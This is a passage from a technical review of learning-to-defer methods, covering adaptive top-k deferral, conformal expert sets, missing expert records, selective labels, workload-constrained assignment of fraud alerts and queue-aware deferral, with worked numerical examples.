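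An adaptive version, top-$k(x)$, chooses the number of experts for each case. A second model learns how far down the ranking to go, and its loss can include the error of the combined answer as well as the total deferral cost. But the ranking is already fixed at this step, so the system can't skip an expert who merely repeats the one above.

The main experiment predicted house prices in the California Housing dataset, with six options to consult. The adaptive version consulted 4.77 on average and had an error of 6.23, almost the same as the 6.21 from consulting all six. But this measure, the minimum root-mean-square error, appears to score only the best prediction, which nobody could identify without knowing the true price. When the system averaged the chosen predictions, as it could in practice, the error was 8.53 with an adaptive number of options and 10.08 with a fixed number. This second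 comparison is better evidence for choosing $k$ case by case. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) also found higher accuracy at lower consultation cost with an adaptive $k$ on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

### Conformal prediction and sets of experts

Conformal prediction offers another way to decide how many options to keep. In its usual form, it turns a classifier's single answer into a set of plausible labels. It needs a calibration set of cases with known labels that the classifier did not train on, and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, say 10%. The simplest version has three steps:

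1. For each calibration case, compute one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high score means the true label surprised the classifier.
2. Find the threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed, with a small correction for the size of the calibration set.
3. For a new case, keep every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An image with probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.10 for deer gets the set {cat, dog}. Across new cases, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its sets will be large. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases, so it no longer holds if, for example, fraudsters change their methods. It is also an average, so the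 set may miss the true label more often for some kinds of case.

Verma and colleagues applied the idea to experts with a conformal ensemble, a set of experts meant to contain the best one for the case with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Past cases show who was right but not who was most likely to be right. In their first version, experts who guessed correctly despite a low estimated accuracy therefore made the sets larger, sometimes until they included almost everyone. A second version limits the average share of correct experts that the set leaves out, and penalises experts whose estimated accuracy is low. The experts in the set then vote.

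The test used CIFAR-10 images and ten simulated experts, who were always right on some classes and unreliable on the rest. When only one or two experts were reliable, the conformal ensembles reached about 90% accuracy, while a fixed group of the five top-ranked experts stayed below 80%. With three or more reliable experts, the two methods did equally well, since three experts are a majority of five.

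The guarantee covers who is in the set, but their vote can still be wrong. Suppose a set contains one analyst who is right 95% of the time and two who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority vote is right only 81.6% of the time, so the best analyst would do better alone. Weighting votes by estimated accuracy would reduce this problem.

Verma and colleagues recommend ensembles where asking another expert is easy, for example because the system can message everyone at once. Messaging everyone at once shortens the wait for an answer, but each recipient still spends time on the case.

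### Picking one expert from a set of labels

*No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses conformal prediction to choose a single expert without training a rejector. If the conformal prediction set contains one label, the classifier decides. If it contains several, the system picks the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. For the set {cat, dog}, an expert who is right 90% of the time overall but rarely confuses cats with dogs can be a better choice than one who is right 95% of the time overall.

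The score counts only past cases where both the true label and the expert's answer were in the set. An expert who calls half of all cats "deer" but never confuses cats with dogs would therefore get a perfect score for {cat, dog}. The method also assumes that an expert is equally good on every image of a class, whereas a trained rejector can learn that a particular expert struggles with certain images, such as dark photographs.

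Bary and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which contains recorded labels from 2,571 people, with at least 47 labels per image. The best configuration reached 99.57% accuracy, compared with 92.39% for its classifier alone and 98.95% for the most accurate person available for each image. It still sent 5,645 of the 9,000 test images to people. The reported workload reduction of up to 11 times refers to images per person consulted, which fell from about 49 to 4 because the method spread the work over more people, while the total number of human answers fell by only 37%.

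On ImageNet16-H, where 145 people labelled distorted photographs, the best accuracy was 99.40%, against 99.14% for the classifier alone. The system deferred about 4 of 200 images. The classifier saw the photographs without the distortion, so people had little chance to help. On both datasets, Bary and colleagues reported results for the miss rate $\alpha$ that gave the highest accuracy, so these are best-case results. The method also needs a good record of each person's answers. When it had about 15 examples per class from each person, or 150 per person in all, its accuracy on CIFAR-10H fell to roughly that of the best available person.

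### Combining a person's answer with the classifier's

A second human opinion is expensive, but the classifier's opinion is already available. Suppose a classifier has correctly ruled out deer for an image and gives cat and dog equal probability. An expert is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are split equally between the other two labels. Deferring to the expert gives 80% accuracy. But when the expert answers "deer", which happens 10% of the time, the system can reject that answer and choose between cat and dog. It will be right in half of those cases, which raises accuracy to 85%.

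This gain requires a third label. With two labels, such as "fraud" and "legitimate", the classifier's answer on a given purchase is fixed, so a combined rule can only keep that answer, follow the analyst's or reverse the analyst's. Reversing is best only if the analyst does worse than chance on such purchases. Otherwise, combining the answers does no better than the best deferral rule, which already chooses between the classifier and the analyst.

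Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, built a system that chooses among $2J+1$ options when there are $J$ experts: the classifier alone, each expert alone, and the classifier combined with each expert. For a combined answer, a small network takes the classifier's probabilities, the expert's label and the expert's identity, and produces new probabilities. Because its input includes the expert's identity, the network can learn which experts to trust when they give a particular label, such as "deer".

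Without a limit, such a system tends to involve a person in nearly every case. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a minimum coverage $\varepsilon$ and add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\beta\,\big[\max(0,\;\varepsilon-\bar g)\big]^2 .$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average probability that the system gives to "classifier alone", and the weight $\beta$ grows during training. The penalty controls this average, not the number of cases the classifier decides. A system that gave "classifier alone" a probability of 0.4 on every case, and one expert 0.6, would meet a 40% target even though the classifier decided no cases. This did not happen in the reported check on Galaxy Zoo, a set of galaxy photographs, where the average matched actual coverage.

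Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one kind of option. The table summarises accuracy over all coverage levels as the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, in percent.

| Data | Experts | Full system | No combined answers | No expert-alone answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 simulated | 93.57 | 92.37 | 92.80 |
| MiceBone | 8 real annotators | 85.27 | 84.05 | 84.45 |

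Combined answers added about 1.2 points on both datasets. The gain on MiceBone is more informative because it comes from real annotators, each 84% to 86% accurate. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with a third simulated expert, then levelled off even when dozens more were added. The first three experts together covered every group of classes, so later ones added no new speciality.

### Choosing what the expert sees

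An expert's accuracy also depends on the information they receive. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system choose both the expert and one source of extra information, which they call "advice". This can be a model's prediction or another source, such as a customer's device history.

The system chooses before it sees what the source contains. The optimal rule finds the best source for each expert, including none, and then compares the experts on that basis. In this example, device history costs 0.05 and neither analyst has a deferral cost:

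| Analyst | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with device history | Value with device history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

A system that picked the analyst first would choose A, find that the history isn't worth obtaining for A, and end with a value of 0.80. The best choice is B with the history, which has a value of 0.87. The ranking of experts can therefore change when the system controls what they see.

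Montreuil and colleagues proved that an obvious way to train such a system, multiplying one smooth loss for the choice of expert by another for the choice of source, is inconsistent. Suppose the first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. With exponential losses, however, training scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs, and a lower score is better. The first expert's high cost with advice raises its score to 0.60, even though the best choice uses no advice. The second expert scores 0.40, so the system picks the second.

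Giving each pair of expert and source its own score restores consistency. Montreuil and colleagues proposed another method that makes better use of the data. It takes one expert without advice as a reference and estimates how often each pair errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If the reference errs on 20% of cases, and a pair errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the pair's overall error rate is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.20$.

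They tested it on FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, and on a fraud dataset. Each test had three models as experts and four paid sources. At one set of fees, the average loss (errors plus fees) was 0.576 on FEVER, compared with 0.584 when every pair had its own score. On the fraud data, it was 0.253 compared with 0.258. These gains are small and were measured on the same development data that guided the tuning, and no people took part in the tests.

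### Do the tests include shared errors?

The strongest argument for a vote assumes that experts err independently, and the tests provide little evidence of how independent real experts are. In the conformal ensemble experiment, the simulated experts failed together on classes that few of them knew. But flaws in an individual image, such as blur, could not mislead several of them at once, as they might mislead several people. Verma and colleagues also assume independent experts in their consistency proof for the softmax loss. The proof doesn't need this assumption, because the loss has a separate term for each expert, but the accuracy of the vote depends on it.

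The recorded answers in CIFAR-10H and MiceBone come from real people, so they include any mistakes those people share. But the systems of Bary and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use only one person's answer per case, so we can't tell from these results how well a vote would work. Shared mistakes can still harm training. Zhang and colleagues trained without ground truth, using a consensus of the annotators' labels and the classifier's predictions instead. If most annotators make the same mistake, the consensus is likely to repeat it, and the system learns to rely on the people who were wrong.

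A team can measure how much analysts' errors overlap by having several analysts review the same purchases independently. Two analysts who each err 20% of the time would both be wrong on 4% of purchases if their errors were independent. In the reference example above, the two options are both wrong on $0.2\times0.6=12\%$ of cases. If every pair among three such analysts overlapped that much, their majority vote could be anywhere from 72% to 88% accurate, depending on how often all three were wrong together. Scoring the vote directly is therefore safer than inferring its accuracy from pairs.

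The sample should consist of purchases that the system would defer. These are often ambiguous, and the same details may mislead all the experts. A sample of ordinary purchases could therefore make second and third opinions look more useful than they are.

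## What if experts' past decisions are missing, or the experts change?

Training with the standard losses requires every analyst's answer on every past purchase, but a fraud team usually has at most one analyst's answer per purchase, and none for purchases that an earlier system decided alone. The team also changes as analysts leave, new ones join, and those who stay improve or get tired.

### How filling in the gaps goes wrong

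Leitão and colleagues warned that predicting the missing answers from the recorded ones can go badly wrong when the two sets of cases differ. Suppose a team has data on 1,000 gift-card purchases. An earlier system sent an analyst the 100 that looked hardest, and the analyst was right on 60. The analyst never reviewed the other 900, which were easier, but would have been right on 855 of them.

| Purchases | Classifier right | Analyst right, as filled in | Analyst right, in fact |
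|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard, reviewed | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 900 easy, not reviewed | 810 | 540 | 855 |

The analyst was right on 60% of the reviewed purchases, so a simple model fitted to them predicts the same accuracy on all the others. The new system therefore decides the easy purchases itself and gets 870 of the 1,000 right. Deferring every purchase to the analyst would have gotten 915 right, which is better if reviews cost nothing. A more flexible model could tell easy purchases from hard ones, but it would still have none of the analyst's decisions on the easy ones to learn from.

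An analyst's record can also overstate their accuracy on typical purchases, for example if colleagues pass refund scams to whoever is best at catching them. If colleagues choose which purchases to pass on based on something the data don't include, such as a customer's tone on the phone, even two purchases with identical data may not be comparable.

### Estimating missing answers during training

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro fill in the gaps and train the deferral rule at the same time. Their method, which Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, describe as a mixture of experts, includes a model of each expert as well as the classifier and the rejector. Training alternates between two steps:

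1. Use the current models to estimate the probability of each possible value of a missing answer, and the probability that each party is the one to rely on for the case.
2. Refit all the models, using those probabilities in place of the missing data.

The estimate of a missing answer also uses the ground truth. If $w_j$ is the current probability of relying on expert $j$, the probability that this expert would have answered $t$ is proportional to

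$$P_j(t\mid x)\;P(y\mid t)^{\,w_j}.$$

The second factor measures how well the answer $t$ fits the true label $y$. Suppose there are two labels, the model of the expert gives a 60% chance of a right answer, and the second factor is 0.9 for the right answer and 0.1 for the wrong one. The estimate stays at 60% with $w_j=0$ and rises to 93% with $w_j=1$. The next refit uses that higher figure, so an early preference for one expert could reinforce itself.

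Nguyen and colleagues tested the method by deleting recorded answers at random. They compared it with a system that skips the missing answers and with systems that first fill them in using a separate model. The table gives the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, in percent, with 70% of the answers deleted. The "filled in first" column shows the better of two such systems.

| Data | Experts | Nothing missing | Gaps skipped | Gaps filled in first | Probabilistic method |
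|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 simulated | 75.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang | 2 real annotators | 89.5 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone | 8 real annotators | 79.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

On CIFAR-100, the probabilistic method recovered nearly half of the performance lost to missing answers. Filling in the missing answers first did worse than skipping them. The simulated experts' errors were random, so an expert's answer on one image was a poor predictor of their answer on a similar one.

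Oddly, every method did better on MiceBone with most of the answers missing than with all present. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. Deleting answers changed which annotator looked best in training. The gains on this dataset are therefore weak evidence of how well the method recovers lost answers.

Random deletion also does not reproduce the gift-card problem, and the method cannot correct for it because its model does not describe why an answer is missing. A team can reduce the problem by sending analysts a small random sample of all purchases, including those the classifier is confident about.

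### Learning about a new expert from a few decisions

A new analyst has no record of past decisions. A system can treat newcomers as average members of the profession, but then it doesn't take advantage of the good ones. Suppose that on some type of purchase, half of all analysts are right 95% of the time, the other half are right 55% of the time, and the classifier is right 80% of the time. The average analyst is right 75% of the time, so the system never defers and is right 80% of the time. A system that could tell the two groups apart would defer only to the better analysts and be right 87.5% of the time on average.

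In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) give the rejector a *context set*, a few past cases with the ground truth and the expert's answers. The rejector can then estimate that expert's chance of being right and apply the usual rule.

One version of the system takes a model of a typical expert and briefly retrains it on the context set. Another uses a network to summarise the context set, and can give more weight to past cases that resemble the current one. Different experts can label different training cases, so no expert has to label them all. Tailor and colleagues proved that softmax and one-vs-all losses are consistent in this setting. The system performed well in tests on everyday images, traffic signs and skin lesions, even as the experts became more varied.

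A context set contains little information by itself. If an analyst is right 80% of the time, the share of right answers in a sample of 20 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The system makes up for this with what it learned about other analysts, so it must assume that the new analyst comes from the same population.

Training such a system still takes many answers from many experts. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, generate most of these answers. A network takes an expert's context set and predicts whether that expert would be right on a new image. If the prediction is yes, the method records the true label as the expert's answer. Otherwise, it records a random wrong label. In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, the network had 20 real answers from each of ten simulated experts. As the number of real answers grew,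 systems trained on the generated labels quickly approached the accuracy of systems trained on complete answers.

The simulated experts made this task easier than it would be with people. Each was always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two, so one answer per class would be enough to tell which classes an expert gets right. Assessing an analyst who is right 80% of the time on every kind of fraud would take many more answers. With little data, the conformal method of Bary and colleagues, which trains no rejector, matched or beat trained systems while using up to 91.3% fewer expert labels.

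*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (2026) deals with new experts whose strengths differ from those of the experts in the training data. Suppose the labels are types of fraud, and every analyst in the training data was best at refund scams. A network that receives each expert's accuracy on each label, in a fixed order, can learn to defer whenever the refund-scam figure is high. This shortcut fails when a specialist in stolen cards joins the team.

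The identity-free method first estimates the expert's accuracy on each label, and the uncertainty of that estimate, by combining the expert's answers in the context set with a starting assumption. For instance, if the starting assumption counts as eight right answers and two wrong ones, and the expert then gets one right and three wrong, the estimate is 9 out of 14, or 64%. The new answers alone would give 25%. The rejector receives no label identities, only values such as the classifier's confidence in its top label and the expert's estimated accuracy on that same label, which mean the same thing for any speciality.

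In tests on medical images, and on ImageNet-16H with real annotators, the method adapted better than earlier ones to unseen experts, including experts unlike those in training, and used fewer annotations. But an expert's profile is the same for every case, so the system can't learn that someone struggles with, say, blurred scans.

### Learning only from the expert who was asked

All these methods train on a fixed set of past cases, but an online method keeps learning while it works. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles a stream of cases, each with its own list of available experts. For each case, the system picks a label or an expert, then finds out only whether that choice was right, not what the other experts would have said.

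To avoid the gift-card problem, the system makes some choices at random and records the probability of each. If it had a 2% chance of asking a certain analyst about a purchase, and did ask, the result counts 50 times in training because it also represents the 49 similar purchases, on average, that the system didn't ask that analyst about. The system in the gift-card example had no chance of asking about easy purchases, so no weighting could have repaired its data.

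A drawback of these random choices is that the system would approve or decline some purchases by chance, because the random options include the labels. For case number $t$, the system chooses at random with probability $t^{-1/3}$, capped at one half. That is 10% at the thousandth purchase and 1% at the millionth. This adds up to about 15,000 random choices in the first million purchases.

*Regret* measures how much a system loses while it learns. It is the system's total expected loss over $T$ cases minus that of the best fixed strategy, chosen with hindsight:

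$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[L_t(\text{system})]\;-\;\min_{h}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[L_t(h)].$$

If the system's losses add up to 120 over 1,000 purchases and the best fixed strategy's add up to 100, the regret is 20, or 0.02 per purchase. Dang and colleagues proved that their method's expected regret is at most a constant times

$$(B\,N^{3/2}\rho+1)\;T^{2/3},$$

where $N$ is the number of labels plus experts, and $B$ and $\rho$ limit the size of the model's weights and inputs. The average regret per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly: making the bound on it ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many cases.

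Low regret doesn't guarantee that a system keeps up with change. Suppose analyst A is right 90% of the time in the first half of the year and 50% in the second, and analyst B the reverse. Any strategy that sticks with one of them is right 70% of the time, so a system with that accuracy could have zero regret, even though switching from A to B in July would raise it to 90%. The bound doesn't cover this example unless the inputs include the date, because its proof requires a single linear strategy that does as well on the surrogate loss as choosing the best strategy separately for each case.

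Dang and colleagues also proved a faster rate, proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, for streams in which one option is clearly best in every case. This condition excludes useful experts. Each label's score is its probability, each expert's score is one minus their expected cost, and the best option must hold at least $1-1/\sqrt{T}$ of the total. The labels' scores add up to 1, so no expert can hold more than half. Over 10,000 cases, one label would need 99% of the total, leaving about 1% for all the experts together. Every expert would have to be almost always wrong or extremely expensive, so there would be no reason to defer.

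The main experiment used three simulated experts and a stream of 100,000 news stories in four categories. Each expert was reliable on two categories and guessed on the other two, and the experts' specialities and availability changed during the stream. The system's accuracy rose over time, and the experts it chose were usually right on the stories it sent them. Dang and colleagues used a different update rule and exploration schedule from those in the proofs, so the bounds don't apply directly to this result.

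### Experts who tire or improve

An expert's reliability can vary with the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The optimal deferral rule stays the same, except that the expert's chance of being correct depends on the time as well as the case.

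Mou and colleagues built two versions of a system that accounts for time. One learns a separate deferral score for each position in a work session, such as the thirtieth image. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert was right the last time the system asked. The table shows system accuracy on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators over 50 images.

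| Annotator | Time ignored | Score for each position | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| 1004 | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| 54 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

Most of the gain came from learning a timetable of when each annotator does well. As the last column shows, the network lost at most 0.4 points without any feedback on the expert's answers. Feedback helped more when an expert departed from the timetable, but it added only about 0.6 points even when annotator 454's accuracy temporarily fell by 15 points.

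Mou and colleagues also replayed the 200 answers each annotator had actually given. The recurrent network outperformed the system that ignored time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. These gains are close to the simulated ones, although the smallest could be due to chance. This is fairly good evidence that the method works with real answers, at least for annotators whose pattern the system learned in advance.

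The other tests used invented or exaggerated patterns. For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the curve's shape from a study of tired radiology trainees and exaggerated it to make the differences between methods clearer. With the recurrent network, the average AUROC, the chance that the system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose from 0.792 to 0.836. For hate speech, accuracy improved by 1.35 points when the expert steadily declined, by 1.33 when they warmed up and then tired, and by 0.88 when they got better with practice.

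Both versions train on the expert's answer at every position in the session, so they again need complete records. They also model tiredness as depending only on time, although the number of cases the system assigns may cause some of it. Once the system stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no new answers that could show the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check, much like the random choices in the online method.

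### When the decision hides the outcome

Even with a complete record of loan officers' decisions, nobody knows whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines whether the true outcome is observed. Fraud review has the same problem with declined purchases.

Suppose an officer approves 60 of 100 applicants, and 54 of them repay. The officer was right about 94 of the 100 if all 40 refused applicants would have defaulted, but only 54 if all 40 would have repaid. More records of the same kind won't narrow this range. Scoring only the approved loans gives 90%, but that ignores the refusals, where a cautious officer and a careless one may differ most.

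The methods described so far assume that the outcomes they need are known. Nguyen et al. and Mou et al. use the ground truth for every training case, and Tailor et al. use it for every case in the context set. The online method needs to know after each case whether its choice was right, but a lender can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It can recover some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, though this leads to more defaults. Random approval is harder to justify where a wrong approval could injure someone.

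### When experts know something the system doesn't

*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) models experts who have information the system lacks. It concludes that a model usually can't imitate these experts accurately, because nobody knows how much weight they give to the extra information. This is a problem for every method that generates expert answers or fills in missing ones.

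The extra information does less harm if the data contain every expert's answer and every outcome. The system can then measure how often each expert is right on cases that look alike, even if the data don't show why. It does more harm when it also affects which outcomes the data contain. This is a form of *hidden confounding*, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the decision and the outcome.

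Suppose a loan officer interviews 200 applicants with identical records. The officer learns that 100 of them have a secure job and approves only those. Of these, 95 repay. Of the 100 refused applicants, 40 would have repaid. A classifier trained on the approved loans predicts a 95% chance of repayment for any applicant with this record, so it approves all 200.

| Decision-maker | Accuracy on approved loans | Accuracy on all 200 applicants |
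|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 95% | 67.5% |
| Officer | 95% | 77.5% |

On the loans with known outcomes, the classifier and the officer look equally good, so any positive deferral cost makes the system keep these applications. But the officer is actually ten points better, because the interview separates applicants the classifier can't tell apart.

Filling in the missing outcomes from the recorded ones would repeat the mistake. It assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same record are equally likely to repay, which is false because the officer also uses interviews to decide. The lender can't check this assumption from the recorded data because the refused applicants' outcomes are missing. Sending applications to officers at random would make the officers' records comparable, but each officer would still refuse applicants whose outcomes nobody sees. To learn how many of those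 applicants would repay, the lender would have to approve some of them at random.

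## How should cases be shared out when human time is limited?

Suppose two fraud analysts, A and B, each have time to review one more purchase, and two purchases are waiting. The table gives each analyst's chance of being right about each purchase.

| Analyst | Hard purchase | Easy purchase |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 |

A is more accurate than B on both purchases, so a rule applied to one case at a time assigns both to A, who has time for only one. If A takes the easy purchase and B the hard one, the expected number of correct decisions is $0.98+0.60=1.58$. If A takes the hard one and B the easy one, it is $0.95+0.95=1.90$. A is slightly more accurate on the easy purchase than on the hard one, but A's advantage over B is 35 percentage points on the hard purchase and only 3 on the easy one.

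A simple fix is to fill the best analyst's slots first, then the next best's. The result depends on the order in which the purchases arrive. The team gets the 1.90 if the hard purchase comes first and the 1.58 if the easy one does.

### Assignment as constrained optimisation

A better approach plans all the waiting cases together. Let $P_{ij}$ be the estimated chance that option $j$, an analyst or the classifier, is right on case $i$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if option $j$ gets case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $H_j$ be the number of cases that option $j$ can handle. The best plan solves

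$$\max_a\;\sum_i\sum_j P_{ij}\,a_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j a_{ij}=1\;\text{ for every case},\quad \sum_i a_{ij}\le H_j\;\text{ for every option}.$$

The first condition gives each case to exactly one option, and the second keeps everyone within their limit.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) proved in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that when the limits are long-run shares of the cases, the best policy subtracts a fixed penalty from each agent's chance of being right and picks the agent with the highest result. With a penalty of 0.10 for A and none for B, A gets the hard purchase (0.85 against B's 0.60) and B gets the easy one (0.95 against A's 0.88). Any penalty for A between 0.03 and 0.35 gives the same assignment. The penalty replaces the deferral cost in the earlier rules, but it depends on how scarce each analyst's time is rather than on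 what a review costs.

Wu and colleagues also estimate the prices while the system runs. Each agent has a running total, which rises by one when the agent receives a case and falls by the agent's target share after every case, whoever receives it, but never below zero. The agent's price is a multiple of this total, and the system subtracts it from the agent's estimated accuracy. If an analyst with a target share of 5% starts at zero and receives three purchases in a row, the total reaches 2.85. With a multiplier of 0.02, that lowers the analyst's score by 0.057. A larger multiplier keeps workloads closer to their targets, but the system then passes over the best agent more often. This method controls an analyst's share over weeks, but the analyst may still get too many cases in one afternoon.

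### Planning a batch of fraud alerts

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assign cases in batches, such as one day's alerts, with a separate workload limit for each analyst. Their method, DeCCaF, uses two models. A classifier estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and a model of the whole team estimates the chance that a given analyst would judge that case correctly. Each past decision is one training example for the team model, so each case needs an answer from only one analyst. Estimates for analysts with short records also benefit from the data on their colleagues.

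Missing a fraud usually costs more than turning away an honest customer. In the central scenario, a missed fraud costs about 18 times as much as a false alarm. DeCCaF weights each training case by the cost of getting it wrong, which is 1 for a fraudulent application and 0.057 for a legitimate one. Consider an application with a 10% chance of fraud. After weighting, fraud counts for 0.10 and legitimacy for $0.90\times0.057=0.051$, which makes the weighted probability of fraud 66%, so the classifier rejects the application. Rejecting has a lower expected cost than accepting, 0.051 compared with 0.10.

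The weighting finds the lowest-cost decision on each case, but it doesn't share out scarce time correctly, because the assignment step adds up the weighted probabilities as if every case had the same amount at stake. Suppose an analyst with one slot left could raise the weighted chance of a correct decision by 5 points on the application above, or by 8 points on one with a 1% chance of fraud. DeCCaF would choose the second case, but reviewing the first would save the equivalent of 0.0076 missed frauds, compared with 0.0053 for the second. Multiplying each case's probabilities by its average cost at stake (0.151 for the first and 0.066 for the second) would fix the problem.

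Alves and colleagues assign cases using a constraint-programming solver with a time limit. Allowing more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement. If the two conditions above are the only ones, linear programming would also find an exact solution efficiently, so larger teams should not be an obstacle.

They tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications with nine simulated analysts, whose errors depended on the details of each application. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the classifier and the analysts each handled about a tenth of these alerts. The main comparison was with a one-vs-all system that modelled each analyst separately and sent a case to the next-best analyst when the best one had no capacity left. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counting as 1.

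| Alert model's false-positive rate | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

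DeCCaF had a 6% to 15% lower misclassification cost than one-vs-all. The difference was statistically significant in every scenario except the first, where DeCCaF was not clearly better than random assignment either.

Alves and colleagues attribute DeCCaF's gain to its joint model of the team, but DeCCaF, unlike its rival, also plans the whole batch at once, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects. Planning may account for much of the gain. When false alarms cost least, DeCCaF still cut the total cost by 15% at the higher alert rate, even though neither method could reliably rank cases by an analyst's chance of being right. The simulation also assigned past alerts to analysts at random, which avoided the bias in the earlier gift-card example.

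### When cases have to wait

Batch planning requires cases to wait until the plan is ready. Online purchases arrive one at a time, and each deferred purchase joins a queue. Waiting time grows much faster than workload. If a reviewer takes six minutes per case on average, and both arrivals and review times vary at random, the standard queueing model gives an average wait of 6 minutes at five cases an hour, 24 minutes at eight and 54 minutes at nine. *Queue & AI* (2026) therefore values reviewer time by the extra waiting that a little more demand for it causes across all tasks. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models several reviewers who share a queue, with a penalty for delay that can rise faster than the backlog.

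Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best deferral rule for a queue and show how to learn it. A language model answers each query with one of $K$ confidence levels, based for instance on how many of 20 generated answers agree. The system either accepts the answer or puts the query in a queue for experts, who are always right in this model. The cost of each round is

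$$c_{\text{wait}}\,B\;+\;c_{\text{review}}\,A\;+\;c_{\text{error}}\,(1-A)(1-Y),$$

where $B$ is the number of queries waiting, $A$ is 1 if the system defers, and $Y$ is 1 if the language model's answer is right. If $h_j$ is the model's accuracy at confidence level $j$, the system should defer when

$$c_{\text{error}}\,(1-h_j)\;>\;M_t(B).$$

The right-hand side is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in later costs from adding one query to the queue. The deferral cost therefore rises with the backlog.

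In the main experiment, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a query in any round. Deferring a query to an empty queue adds a penalty of at least 0.31, including 0.06 for the expected wait, so it can be worthwhile only if the language model's chance of being right is below 69%. With five queries ahead, the expected wait alone adds 0.48, and the threshold drops to 27% or less. It is often even lower because deferring a query also makes later ones wait longer.

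The system has to learn the accuracies $h_j$ as it works, but it finds out whether an answer was right only after it defers the query and an expert finishes the review. The algorithm, KL-PBD, estimates each accuracy as the lowest value that is still plausible given the completed reviews, starting from zero. It therefore defers more often while it has little evidence, but still takes the queue into account. If it used the average accuracy so far, a few lucky answers at one confidence level could make it accept all later answers at that level, and it would get no more reviews there to correct the estimate.

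Regret is an algorithm's extra cost compared with a policy that knows every accuracy and faces the same queue. Over $T$ rounds, KL-PBD's regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many queries, the bound on regret per query is about ten times smaller. If every accuracy is at least $\gamma$ away from the thresholds for deferring, regret grows only in proportion to $K\log T/\gamma$. Saketos and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the worst-case rate by more than logarithmic factors.

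They tested the algorithm on mathematics and medical questions, using answers from small Qwen models. On the medical questions, the models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and a system that trusted that confidence had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of KL-PBD. On the mathematics questions, where confidence was more informative, trusting it worked about as well as KL-PBD. Taking the queue into account did not help when experts finished each query before the next arrived, but it helped a lot when they were slower.

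No people took part in these tests. The assumption that experts are always right also leaves out the comparison between the expert's accuracy and the model's, which is a central part of learning to defer. A fallible expert would sometimes give the algorithm wrong labels to learn from.

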